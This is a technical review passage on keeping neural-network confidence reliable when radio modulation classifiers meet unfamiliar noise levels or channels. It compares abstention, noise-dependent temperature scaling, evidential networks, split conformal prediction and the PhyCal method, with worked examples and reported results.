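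Nourolahi and Ghasemi tested abstention on radio signals. Their network classifies each signal as one of four modulations and estimates its signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio (SINR), which counts interference from other transmitters as well as noise. It also outputs a variance for the SINR estimate. They combined the entropy of the modulation probabilities with the estimated spread of the SINR into a single score, and withheld the signals with the highest scores. The training and test data both covered SINRs from about −10 to 20 dB, but some test signals passed through a type of channel absent from the training data.

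On this unfamiliar channel, the network misclassified 59.3% of all signals. Its uncertainty score still ranked the answers usefully, but 45.8% of the more confident half were wrong. For a conventional network trained on both tasks, keeping the more confident half reduced the error rate only from 67.9% to 65.4%.

These error rates pool all the SINRs, so the score may mainly have separated strong signals from weak ones. On familiar channels, the network was right 50% of the time overall and about 79% of the time at 10 dB and above. If all seven SINR levels were equally common, selecting the strongest 43% of signals by SINR alone could therefore reduce the error rate from 50% to about 21%. Below 0 dB, all the classifiers were close to guessing, so no threshold could make their answers reliable.

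The same score didn't help with the SINR estimate. On the unfamiliar channel, the average error was 4.70 dB for all signals, 4.67 dB when the network gave estimates for about 80% of them, and 4.81 dB when it gave estimates for half.

The network also gave a 90% interval for each SINR. On familiar channels, 90.8% of these intervals contained the true value, but only 76.4% did on the unfamiliar channel. An engineer could still use the uncertainty score on that channel to decide which modulation answers to check first, but could not rely on the intervals' stated 90% coverage or on an error rate measured on familiar channels.

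## How can confidence be kept reliable when the noise level is unknown?

At noise levels included in training, an engineer can keep confidence close to accuracy by correcting it separately at each level. Unseen noise levels have no labelled signals to correct against, so any correction has to start from an estimate of how noisy the received signal is. PhyCal (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses such an estimate. In simulated noise, it kept the coverage of 90% prediction sets close to 90% without any labelled noisy signals. It did worse when the channel changed in ways its simulations didn't include.

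### Training on a range of noise levels

The simplest remedy is to include the expected noise levels in the training data. *The Importance of Being Earnest* (2018) tested a modulation classifier on signals at five signal-to-noise ratios from 0 to 20 dB. When trained on all five, the classifier was right 97.9% of the time on average and more than 90% at each ratio, but when trained only at 10 dB, it was significantly less accurate at the other ratios.

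Adding noisy signals to the training data may reduce accuracy on clean ones. In *AI/ML-Based Automatic Modulation Recognition*, networks trained only on high signal-to-noise ratios were the most accurate above 0 dB, while training from −18 to 18 dB gave the best overall accuracy, 63%. *Efficient Training of Deep Classifiers for Wireless Source Identification* (2019) seems to contradict this. Networks trained on all noise levels did better at high ratios than networks trained only at the level used in the test, and worse at low ratios.

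The amount of training data may explain the difference, because a network trained at a single ratio sees only a small part of the dataset. When the researchers cut the mixed training set to an eighth of the dataset, the resulting network was less accurate than the single-ratio networks at every test ratio, even though it still had more training data. Mixing noise levels therefore reduces accuracy, but a large training set can outweigh this loss when the signal is clear.

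Networks trained for one noise level also work well only over a narrow range. In *Fast Deep Learning for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2019), training at a single signal-to-noise ratio between −10 and 0 dB gave the best results in that range but not on cleaner signals. *Automatic Modulation Classification with Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes the gain from tuning a network to a known ratio as slight. One network trained on the whole range of ratios is therefore a reasonable default.

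These studies measured accuracy, not calibration. Training on every noise level can avoid extreme overconfidence, as it did for Yin and colleagues' small convolutional network, but that network's expected calibration error (ECE) was still about 7% at both low and high signal-to-noise ratios.

The correct confidence also depends on how common each noise level is. In the two-class example of a sender that transmits +1 or −1, the correct confidence for $x = 1$ is 93% when signals at 10 dB and −10 dB are equally common, but 72% when 90% of the signals are at −10 dB. A receiver trained on mostly −10 dB signals would therefore be badly underconfident about $x = 1$ if the two noise levels later became equally common.

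Engineers can add Gaussian noise to clean labelled recordings to make training signals at any lower signal-to-noise ratio, so training can cover this kind of noise. Interference, echoes and hardware distortion are harder to anticipate.

### Correcting confidence at each noise level

Temperature scaling uses one divisor for all signals, but in the two-class example the right divisor changes by a factor of 100 between 10 and −10 dB. A receiver could instead choose the temperature to suit each signal:

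1. Hold out labelled signals at several signal-to-noise ratios.
2. Fit a separate temperature at each ratio.
3. For each new signal, estimate the ratio from the samples and interpolate between the fitted temperatures.

The estimate of the signal-to-noise ratio doesn't have to be exact. At 0 dB, the two-class receiver is right 84% of the time, but the classifier frozen at 10 dB has an average confidence of 98%. The next table shows the average confidence after it is corrected using an estimated ratio.

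| Estimated ratio, when the true one is 0 dB | Average confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 dB | 95% |
| 3 dB | 92% |
| 0 dB | 84% |
| −3 dB | 74% |

Correcting with an estimate that is 5 dB too high is still slightly better than not correcting at all. The method works only between the lowest and highest ratios in the held-out data. Outside that range, the receiver has to extrapolate the temperature, and the held-out data cannot be used to check the result.

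There is little direct evidence on how well this works for modulation classifiers. *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* (2025) proposes a related method for speech, which trains a separate classifier to decide where temperature scaling would help. The method is based on the paper's finding that errors in confidence followed consistent patterns under certain noise levels.

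The evidence for using a single temperature is stronger. *MUSE* (Bhat, Nehvi and colleagues, 2026) used radio waves reflected from people to recognise gestures, positions and individuals. Fitting one temperature for each of four datasets reduced the ECE by 45–70%, from 2.3% to 0.7% on the easiest dataset and from 18.0% to 10.0% on the hardest. All four temperatures were between 1.5 and 1.9, so the network had been overconfident on every dataset. But Bhat and colleagues fitted each temperature on recordings from the same dataset as the test recordings. They also didn't break down the results by noise level, so overconfidence at some levels and underconfidence at others could cancel out in these figures.

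### Networks that estimate evidence

The evidential network that Bhat and colleagues used converts each logit into an amount of evidence $e_c$ for its class, which is never negative. With $C$ classes,

$$p_c = \frac{e_c + 1}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{C}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{C} (e_k + 1)$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$ and $u$ is the uncertainty. Three imaginary signals show what $u$ adds to the probabilities:

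| Evidence for BPSK, QPSK and 8PSK | Probabilities | Uncertainty $u$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 9, 9, 9 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.1 |
| 27, 0, 0 | 0.93, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.1 |

Only $u$ distinguishes the first two signals. However, the network learns only from its training signals how much evidence to assign, so it may not assign low evidence in unseen noise.

Bhat and colleagues trained their network on seven people and tested it on an eighth. Accuracy fell from about 98% to 65%. The evidential uncertainty still separated mistakes from correct predictions fairly well, with an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.78, while a softmax version of the network scored 0.52, close to random. The gap may be smaller for other tasks, because an unfamiliar person is a different kind of change from unfamiliar noise and softmax usually does much better than this on images.

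Rabie, Panagamuwa and Kyriakopoulos (2026), in *ELC*, tested evidential uncertainty on simulated radar pulses at signal-to-noise ratios from −20 to 18 dB. Their network compares a pulse's features with 20 stored prototypes per class, and the evidence shrinks with distance from these prototypes, much as in a radial basis function network. For comparison, they trained a network with a Bayesian final layer, and they discarded the most uncertain answers from both networks.

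| | Dataset | Evidential | Bayesian final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy at low ratios from withholding answers | RadChar | Up to 46% | 5–10% |
| The same | RadNIST | Up to 17% | Up to 15% |

At −10 dB and below, evidential uncertainty was also better at ranking mistakes on RadChar, by 12 percentage points of AUROC, but the two networks were within a point of each other on RadNIST.

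The 46% gain should be interpreted cautiously. Rabie and colleagues applied one threshold to all noise levels, so the network may have classified very few of the pulses at −20 dB. The evidential training also included a penalty for confident mistakes that the Bayesian training lacked, which could explain part of the difference. The researchers didn't report a calibration error or test the networks on noise levels absent from training.

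### Building a set of likely classes

Conformal prediction uses a classifier's probabilities to build a prediction set. It can guarantee the set's coverage even if the probabilities are badly calibrated. The most common version, split conformal prediction, works as follows for a target of 90%:

1. Set aside $n$ labelled signals that the classifier has not trained on.
2. Give each one a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the true class. A high score means that the classifier did badly.
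3. Sort the scores and take the one in position $0.9(n + 1)$, rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For a new signal, include every class whose score, calculated in the same way, is at or below the threshold.

Suppose there are 19 labelled signals. The position is 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the threshold is the second-highest score. If that score is 0.88, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.12. A signal with probabilities of 0.84 for BPSK, 0.11 for QPSK and 0.04 for 8PSK gets a set containing only BPSK. If the probabilities are instead 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, the set contains BPSK and QPSK.

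If the new signal is of the same kind as the 19 others, the score of its true class is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20 scores. The set contains the true class when that score is among the lowest 18, which happens with probability 18/20, or 90%. This guarantee doesn't depend on the classifier's design or the distribution of the signals. By contrast, Cohen, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating AI Models for Few-Shot Demodulation via Conformal Prediction*, point out that formal calibration guarantees for Bayesian learning require strong assumptions about how the data arise.

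The argument does need exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new signals would not change their joint distribution. A change in the mix of noise levels violates this condition. If an engineer sets the threshold for the frozen two-class classifier using signals at 10 dB, its 90% prediction sets contain the true class for 90% of signals at 10 dB but only 55% at −10 dB.

Higher coverage targets need more labelled signals. A 99% target needs at least 99. With 64, the position is 0.99 × 65, which rounds up to 65, but there is no 65th score, so every set has to contain all the classes. Even with enough signals, coverage varies between calibration sets, by about 3 percentage points for a 90% target with 100 signals and 1 point with 1,000.

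Bhat and colleagues also built 90% sets for their four datasets, with coverage of 98.1%, 88.5%, 85.8% and 83.5%. The dataset with the lowest coverage had only about 87 test recordings, so chance could explain part of the shortfall. Reusing data is another possible cause. If the recordings used to set the threshold had also been used to select the network or its temperature, their scores would tend to be lower than those of new recordings, and the threshold would be too low.

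A receiver with limited hardware may need sets of a fixed size. It might have time to try only three demodulators, for example. In this case, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Hoc Conformal Prediction for Reliable Wireless Communications*, fix the size first and then estimate the probability that the set misses the true class. In the simplest case, where the score threshold is the same for every signal, the estimate is

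$$\frac{\text{number of labelled signals missed} + 1}{n + 1}$$

so 60 misses among 1,000 labelled signals give an estimate of 6.1%. They tested more general versions on a network that locates narrowband interference. The network's own probabilities often understated the chance of a miss, particularly when the interference was weak and therefore hard to find. The conformal estimates met their guarantee on average.

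### A correct average that hides failures

The guarantee holds on average across all signals, not at each noise level. Suppose the two-class receiver sets its threshold using equal numbers of signals at 10 and −10 dB. Its 90% sets then contain the true class for nearly 100% of the signals at 10 dB but only 80% of those at −10 dB. This happens even if the receiver is given the noise level and calculates every probability exactly, because the same threshold applies at both levels and nearly all the misses occur at −10 dB. Su and colleagues note that a guarantee for every individual input is generally impossible.

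A guarantee for groups of inputs is possible. An engineer could sort the labelled signals into bands by their estimated signal-to-noise ratio and calculate a separate threshold for each band. Because the same estimator sorts the new signals, the counting argument applies within every band, even if the estimates are poor. However, each band needs labelled signals, so this method works only for noise that is represented in the labelled data.

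Zhang and colleagues measured both problems on simulated signals with 11 modulations. They trained the residual network ResNet-18 on labelled signals at 10 to 18 dB, adapted it using unlabelled noisy signals, and tested it at −6 to 0 dB. Sets calibrated for 90% coverage on the cleaner signals still covered only 56.8% of the noisy ones. Among the six networks they tried, coverage ranged from about 40% to 57%.

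Recalibrating with 1,024 labelled noisy signals restored average coverage to 90.1%. But coverage was 81.3% at −6 dB and 96.3% at 0 dB, so the prediction sets missed the true class about five times as often at −6 dB.

### How PhyCal adjusts the threshold

Earlier conformal methods for radio, such as the one in *Calibrating AI Models for Wireless Communications via Conformal Prediction* (Cohen, Park and colleagues, 2022), assume that the channel stays the same or that labelled signals from the new channel are available. PhyCal needs labelled signals from the old channel but only unlabelled ones from the new channel. It leaves the classifier unchanged and works in four steps.

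PhyCal measures signal quality from the correlations between samples up to seven steps apart, which it arranges in a matrix with eight eigenvalues. The eigenvalues show how the signal's power is divided among eight patterns. A clean modulated signal has most of its power in a few patterns, while white noise spreads its power evenly over all of them. For an idealised signal that stays constant over eight samples, scaled together with its noise to an average power of 1, the smallest eigenvalue equals the noise's share of the total power, which is 0.09 at 10 dB, 0.50 at 0 dB and 0.91 at −10 dB. The measure therefore works even though scaling has removed the difference in power. It also doesn't use the classifier's probabilities, which may be wrong in unfamiliar noise.

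To simulate worse channels, PhyCal makes eight versions of each labelled signal: one unchanged, five with different amounts of Gaussian noise, and two with short echoes and a frequency error. It then trains a small network to predict where the true class ranks among the classifier's choices. The true class is usually ranked first when the signal is clean. For a noisy signal, the small network might give a 40% chance that the true class is ranked first, 25% second, 15% third and 12% fourth.

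If the unlabelled signals from the new channel are clearly noisier than the old ones, PhyCal finds the mixture of simulated versions that best matches their measured quality. When the signal-to-noise ratio dropped from 10–18 dB to −6–0 dB, it correctly attributed the whole change to Gaussian noise.

**Setting the threshold.** PhyCal predicts the coverage on a new batch of unlabelled signals, corrects that prediction using its errors on the matching labelled simulations, and chooses the threshold that should give 90% coverage. In the version with the most even coverage, each set takes classes in the classifier's order until their predicted probabilities add up to the threshold. With a threshold of 90%, the set for the noisy signal above includes the first three classes, which total 80%, and includes the fourth about five times out of six. The set for a clean signal usually has only one class.

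The correction makes coverage accurate if the real channel is a mixture of the simulated ones, or if the predicted ranks remain accurate in the new conditions. If neither is true, the correction doesn't guarantee accurate coverage. Zhang and colleagues also prove that unlabelled signals alone can't remove this limitation.

### What PhyCal achieved and what it cost

The next table gives results for the adapted ResNet-18. The set sizes are averages over four channel changes: a drop in the simulated ratio, a rise in it, and moves from 1 to 6 metres and from 6 to 1 metres on a real radio link.

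| Method, target 90% | Labelled signals from the new channel | Coverage at −6 to 0 dB | Gap between noise levels, in percentage points | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold from the old channel | 0 | 56.8% | 28.4 | 1.38 |
| Old signals reweighted to resemble the new ones | 0 | 66.0% | 23.7 | 1.39 |
| Threshold from the new channel | 1,024 | 90.1% | 15.1 | 1.82 |
| PhyCal, fast version | 0 | 89.8% | 5.4 | 2.04 |
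| PhyCal, full version | 0 | 89.9% | 2.6 | 2.33 |

Reweighting failed because very few clean signals resembled noisy ones. After weighting, the 1,024 labelled signals carried no more information than about 40 equally weighted ones.

PhyCal's coverage is more even, but its sets are larger because noisy signals need more candidates. At a target of 99%, however, its sets for the noisy signals averaged 5.3 classes, compared with 6.4 for sets calibrated with labels. A receiver that tries every candidate would then test about half of the 11 modulations. This is a useful reduction, but it still leaves much uncertainty about a weak signal's modulation.

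The fast version adds only 0.3% to the number of arithmetic operations, but it increased the time per signal on a single processor thread by 49%, from 3.9 to 5.8 milliseconds. The full version, which runs the classifier 13 times to see how the predictions change when it rotates the signal's phase or adds more noise, took 53 milliseconds. These extra runs helped the adapted ResNet-18, but the fast version did better on all three networks that had not been adapted. Measurements from the extra runs may be misleading if the classifier behaves erratically in unfamiliar noise.

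### Where PhyCal fails

PhyCal cannot adjust to a change that its measurements don't detect. Zhang and colleagues tested it on a real link with echoes that arrived 200 and 400 samples late. PhyCal detected almost no change because the signal-to-noise ratio stayed between 20 and 30 dB and it measures patterns only over a few neighbouring samples. After a switch between the direct link and the link with echoes, prediction sets meant to contain the correct class 90% of the time did so only about 84% of the time. Recalibrating with labelled signals kept the coverage error below one percentage point, so the problem was a lack of information about the new channel.

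PhyCal can also fail when the channel improves. It can add noise to labelled signals but can't remove it, so it leaves them unchanged when the new signals are cleaner. On the real link, it calibrated on signals from 6 metres and was then tested on signals from 1 metre. Coverage stayed at 89% or above for the adapted ResNet-18, but fell to between 77% and 82% for three combinations of network design and training. In simulation, a rise in the signal-to-noise ratio caused little trouble. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure on the real link to distortion at close range, which can make a signal unfamiliar to the classifier even when the ratio is higher. Their simulated channels don't include this distortion.

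### Compared with an ensemble or a Bayesian network

The main advantage of ensembles and Bayesian neural networks (BNNs) is that they need no data from the new channel. They can respond to a single unfamiliar signal, whereas PhyCal must first collect a batch. But ensembles and BNNs can still be confident in a wrong answer, and they do not guarantee coverage. Su and colleagues note that in radio, both approaches can remain badly calibrated if the assumed family of models is wrong.

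| Method | Data needed from the new noise level | Network passes per signal | Reliability at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 15 | None | 15 | Depends on whether the members disagree |
| BNN averaging 15 samples | None | 15 | Depends on the posterior and its approximation |
| Temperature chosen by estimated noise | Labelled signals | 1 | Good if the noise estimate is accurate |
| Split conformal prediction | Labelled signals | 1 | Guaranteed on average |
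| PhyCal, fast version | Unlabelled signals | 1 | Approximate, if the simulated channels fit |

Direct comparisons are rare. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ruijs, Kosiakova and Javed, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Khurjekar and Gerstoft estimated the direction a signal came from. Conformal intervals reached their target coverage, but Monte Carlo dropout intervals did not. Zhang and colleagues compared PhyCal with 12 other methods that need no new labels, but not with an ensemble or a BNN.

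The methods can be combined, because conformal prediction and PhyCal both work with any classifier's probabilities. An engineer could train an ensemble on a wide range of noise levels, average its predictions, adjust the temperature to the estimated noise and then build prediction sets. The temperature and the conformal threshold should use separate held-out signals. If the ensemble ranks the true class higher than a single network does, its prediction sets can be smaller at the same coverage. Zhang and colleagues tested PhyCal only on single networks, so it is unknown how much smaller the sets would be with PhyCal.

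An ensemble could also help with changes that PhyCal misses. Long echoes barely affected PhyCal's measurements, but they might make an ensemble's members disagree more than usual. The receiver could then stop relying on its 90% sets until someone had labelled new signals. An engineer could test this by repeating the experiment on the link with echoes, this time with an ensemble, and checking whether disagreement rises when coverage falls.
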